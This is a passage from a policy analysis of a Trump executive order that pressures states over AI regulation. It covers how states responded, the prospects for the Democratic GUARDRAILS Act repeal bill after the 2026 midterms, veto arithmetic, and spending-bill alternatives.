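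Laws on frontier developers are a better test because they are the kind of rule the White House wants to stop. Illinois passed its law, including its audit requirement, while the December order was in force. When a reporter asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threat, she replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." New York also completed its RAISE Act in March. The order probably did not cause the governor's changes to that act, because she had negotiated them by December 19.

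The administration had more success in Republican states, which is consistent with the argument about rural broadband money. The clearest examples are still the Utah bill that died after a White House memo and the Florida bill that the House speaker would not take up. Axios described the White House's calls to state legislators in April as "an ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" substituting for a federal policy. These calls don't require a list from the Commerce Department or a legal theory. When they work, it is because the legislator belongs to the president's party and may want his support.

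That makes it hard to tell how much difference the order made. The Florida speaker, for example, already agreed with the White House and didn't need a threat to be persuaded.

Republican states passed laws on companion chatbots, eight of them in the first half of the year. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, so these laws did not really defy it. Republican legislators mostly kept regulating where the White House had promised to leave them alone, and in at least two states they stopped where it objected. The White House's influence could explain this pattern, but so could the popularity of protecting children from chatbots, which would have helped the chatbot bills even without the order.

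The order may also have had a larger effect than any list of failed bills shows. A legislator in a small state who read about the broadband condition in December 2025 might have written a bill about something else instead, and no tracking firm would have counted that. But the total number of bills rose, so if the order deterred many legislators, others more than made up for them.

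## What repeal would change and whether it can pass

Congress can void an executive order by passing an ordinary law, and Richards gives two examples. In 1992 George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12806 to set up a federal bank of foetal tissue for research, and in 1993 Congress declared that the order "shall not have any legal effect". Richards dates the repeal to 1992, but the statute he cites is from 1993. In 2005 Congress revoked a 1912 order that had created a naval petroleum reserve.

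The GUARDRAILS Act resembles those two laws in form, but neither is a close precedent. Bush had left office by the time Bill Clinton signed the 1993 law, and the president who issued the 1912 order was long dead. Democrats want to void an order while the president who signed it is still in office and can veto the bill. Such attempts seldom succeed. A president who agrees that an order should end can revoke it himself, so Congress mostly needs a statute when he disagrees. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

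### Why the bill also cuts off the money

Congress cannot void an order that rests on a power the Constitution gives only to the president. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their place of birth on their passports, because only the president may decide which foreign governments the United States recognises.

Most of the December order does not involve any such power. Congress created the broadband programme, the FTC and the FCC, and it decides what federal grants are for. The lawsuits against states are a harder case, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Court described the president's control over criminal investigations and prosecutions as exclusive, and government lawyers could try to extend that reasoning to these civil suits.

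If they succeed, the bill's spending ban could still block the order. Even in *Zivotofsky*, the Court noted that a president who recognises a country still cannot build an embassy there without money from Congress. Congress has withheld money from presidential orders before. In a dozen spending laws between 1997 and 2009, it refused to pay for a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943. In 2009 it also barred agencies from spending money "to implement, administer, or enforce" part of an order by George W. Bush, using nearly the same words as the GUARDRAILS Act.

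### The day after enactment

Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027. Suppose also that by then the Justice Department had sued New York over the RAISE Act, NTIA had refused a small state $300 million in leftover broadband money because of its chatbot law, and the FTC had still not finished its policy statement. (Neither the lawsuit nor the refusal had happened by early December 2026.)

On March 2 the attorney general would no longer have to keep the AI Litigation Task Force and could not pay anyone to carry out the order through it. But other statutes put the attorney general in charge of the federal government's lawsuits. The same lawyers could move to another office in the department and take their files with them if the department could show it was relying on those statutes.

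The lawsuit against New York would continue after repeal unless the department dropped it. The judge would have to decide whether the RAISE Act violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and neither question depends on the order.

New York could ask the judge to stop the case on the ground that the department was forbidden to spend money on it. Medical marijuana cases provide a precedent. Since 2014, Congress has used spending laws to bar the department from preventing states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with their state's law could use the ban to halt their prosecutions.

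That ban covers an activity, regardless of the authority the department claims for it. But the GUARDRAILS Act would ban only spending on Trump's order, so the department could argue that it was suing New York under its ordinary powers. That argument would be even easier to make in a case like Colorado's, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join certain private lawsuits over equal protection.

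Repeal would not automatically end NTIA's refusal of grants under the order. Richards explains that when Barack Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on regulation in 2009, he also told officials to rescind the rules and policies that carried them out. The GUARDRAILS Act has no such instruction. NTIA could no longer enforce the grant condition under the order, but it might claim that the broadband statute allowed the refusal anyway.

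Repeal would make that claim harder to defend. Courts often judge a president's actions by Justice Robert Jackson's test from the *Youngstown* steel case. Under that test, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. The appeals court that ruled against Trump's conditions on "sanctuary" cities in 2018 put them in the last category. The government can now say that Congress has never forbidden a condition about AI laws. After repeal, the small state could reply that Congress had rejected the policy behind the condition, though it would still have to overcome the broadband statute's limits on lawsuits.

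Repeal would affect the FTC least. A separate statute lets the commission issue general statements of policy on deceptive practices, so it could finish its statement without the order. But repeal would let it leave out the claim the order requires, that federal law preempts state AI laws.

Repeal would end the Commerce Department's duty to list onerous state laws, the instruction to agencies to look for grants they could tie to AI policy, and the FCC deadline that depends on the list. Commerce could still publish a report criticising California, but the order would no longer make the state ineligible for broadband money as a result. White House officials could also keep lobbying state legislators, as they did in Utah, because they don't need an order to do so.

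### A second order under another title

Trump could respond to repeal by signing a similar order the next day. He did something like this in his first term, when he restricted travel from certain countries with two executive orders and then a proclamation. The Supreme Court upheld the proclamation without commenting on the switch from executive orders.

President Trump could issue a replacement as a presidential memorandum, which can give agencies the same instructions as an executive order. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's substance determines its legal effect, whatever its title. The White House has to publish a memorandum in the Federal Register only if the president decides that it has general legal effect, so states might learn less about a replacement than they know about the December order.

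A replacement order would have the same weakness as the grant condition, because Trump would be acting against a recent decision of Congress. But a state would have to go to court to benefit from that weakness, and the original order has worked mainly by threatening states with costs they would face before any ruling.

Congress could close this gap by changing the powers that the order relies on. Congress's research service noted in *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation* (2014) that removing the authority behind an order appears to have the same effect as repealing it. For example, Congress could forbid NTIA to consider a state's AI laws when it awards broadband money, and bar the Justice Department from funding lawsuits against those laws. These limits would also apply to any later order or memorandum. But they would be harder to agree on than the sponsors' one-sentence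 repeal, since some Democrats may want the department to be able to sue over a state AI law that really is discriminatory.

### What the midterms changed

The current bill has almost no chance, because Republicans control both chambers until it lapses in early January 2027.

The bill's sponsors could reintroduce it under much better conditions. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House.

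Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Bracy (2026) notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will take over those posts. Ted Cruz will therefore lose control of the Senate committee where the bill has sat since March. Maria Cantwell, who has not sponsored the bill, is next in line if Democrats follow seniority.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Brian Schatz, has also gained influence. On December 1, Democrats unanimously elected him majority whip, the second-ranking post in their Senate leadership (Maui Now, *Schatz unanimously elected Majority Whip for 120th Congress, Senate’s second highest-ranking Democrat*, 2026). A whip counts votes and persuades reluctant colleagues. The leadership team also includes Chris Murphy, who cosponsored Schatz's bill, and Cory Booker and Bernie Sanders, who cosponsored Markey's funding ban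 (Stanton, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026).

Democrats can probably get the bill to a vote in the House and pass it there without Republican support. The Senate is harder because ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes. The table uses Hashim's early figures, at the top of the range he gave, and assumes every Democrat votes for repeal.

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats, at most | Republicans needed |
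|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 261 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could change Senate practice to lower the 60-vote threshold, but they seem unlikely to. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to adjust how the filibuster works, lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule would probably block the bill from that route, since voiding an order has even less to do with the budget than the moratorium did.

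Hashim thinks that four Republican votes for a strong AI law should be easier to find now, because the party's losses will embolden its members to defy Trump. There is some support for this. In September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But a senator can want federal safety rules and still like an order that puts pressure on the states. No Republican had sponsored the repeal bill by late June. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the two Republicans who pressed NTIA in September to release the broadband money, will be replaced by a Democrat, Troy Jackson (MPR News, 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*).

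Democrats have one way to force a Senate vote on part of what the order produces, and they would need only a simple majority to win it. Under the Congressional Review Act, senators cannot filibuster a resolution rejecting an agency's regulation. That law probably covers an FTC policy statement, if the commission issues a final one. It does not cover orders the president signs himself, and he could veto any resolution that Congress passes.

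### The veto

Trump would almost certainly veto a bill whose only purpose is to cancel his order. By Hashim's figures, supporters would need about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans to override the veto. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill, which large majorities of both parties had supported.

The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 is a poor guide to whether Congress would override a veto, since it only removed a clause from a bill that Trump later signed. An override would require Republicans to side with Democrats against a president of their own party, on an order that most of them did not criticise when he signed it.

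Trump might accept repeal as part of a larger deal. He presented the order as a stopgap until Congress sets a national standard, so a national AI law would give him a reason to drop it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI law in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump could sign it, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. Democrats could add the repeal to that law. But Kight and colleagues reported in September that Trump saw no role for Congress on AI, even though his order asks Congress for a statute. He would also have less reason to make a deal if the law left states free to adopt stricter rules, as Representatives Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs now want.

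### A provision in a spending bill

A funding ban inside a spending bill seems more likely to succeed than a separate repeal bill, because vetoing a spending bill risks shutting down the agencies it funds. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists spending negotiations among the Democrats' new sources of power.

Markey has already tried this while in the minority, and there is no sign that his amendment became law. From January 2027 Democrats will write the first drafts, so they can include a ban from the start, and Republicans would have to argue for removing it.

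The ban on using Justice Department money to block state medical marijuana laws shows that a funding ban can work for years even when a president dislikes it. Trump signed spending laws that contained it in his first term. It also suggests better wording than Markey's, since a ban on using money to challenge or penalise state AI laws would also cover a replacement order.

A spending bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have many other demands in the same negotiations. They may not want to risk a shutdown over an order that has not yet cost any state its broadband money. The first regular spending bills that Democrats will draft from the beginning are for the fiscal year that starts on October 1, 2027, when the order will be almost two years old. The ban would last only a year unless Congress renewed it.

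### Whether the bill is mainly a statement of position

There is good reason to think the sponsors never expected to change the law. They introduced a one-sentence bill that would leave Trump free to reissue the order, in a Congress that Republicans controlled, and only about one in six House Democrats signed it. Some of the order's critics also think it has little legal force, which would make repeal largely unnecessary. Markey said he was "confident that the courts will strike down Trump's illegal power grab", as Casper reported in *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has written that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

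Democrats' actions since the election also suggest that repeal is not a priority. Neither Beyer nor Schatz appears to have publicly promised to reintroduce the bill, and neither Schumer nor Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House Speaker, appears to have called for repeal. On November 19, the day Beyer helped release an outline for federal AI safety rules, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader. He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI with outside testing of models, and suggested a special Senate committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He did not mention the order, even though Trump had used it to single out Colorado's law.

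The sponsors can reasonably reply that members of a minority party often introduce bills that cannot pass yet, so that the text and a list of supporters are ready if their party wins. This bill is short enough to fit into almost any larger one. Butler's legal point also does not address the sponsors' complaint about pressure on state legislators. If the House voted for repeal, those legislators would have reason to think Congress was unlikely to back the threat. The vote would also put Republicans who say they support states' rights on record.

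Democrats can also weaken the order without repealing it. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials and ask why the Commerce Department has no public list, whom it consulted, and whether NTIA still plans an AI condition. The Senate can delay Trump's nominees until it gets answers. These steps don't need 60 votes or a presidential signature. They may achieve more in 2027 than a repeal bill, because the order depends on a few officials finishing work they have so far put off.

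Trump's successor could revoke the order in January 2029. From 1993 to 2009, three presidents reversed their predecessors' orders on whether federal contractors must post notices about union membership. If a Democrat won in 2028 and revoked the December order, a repeal enacted in the spring of 2027 would have ended it less than two years early. The repeal would matter for longer if a Republican won, although that president could also sign a new order.
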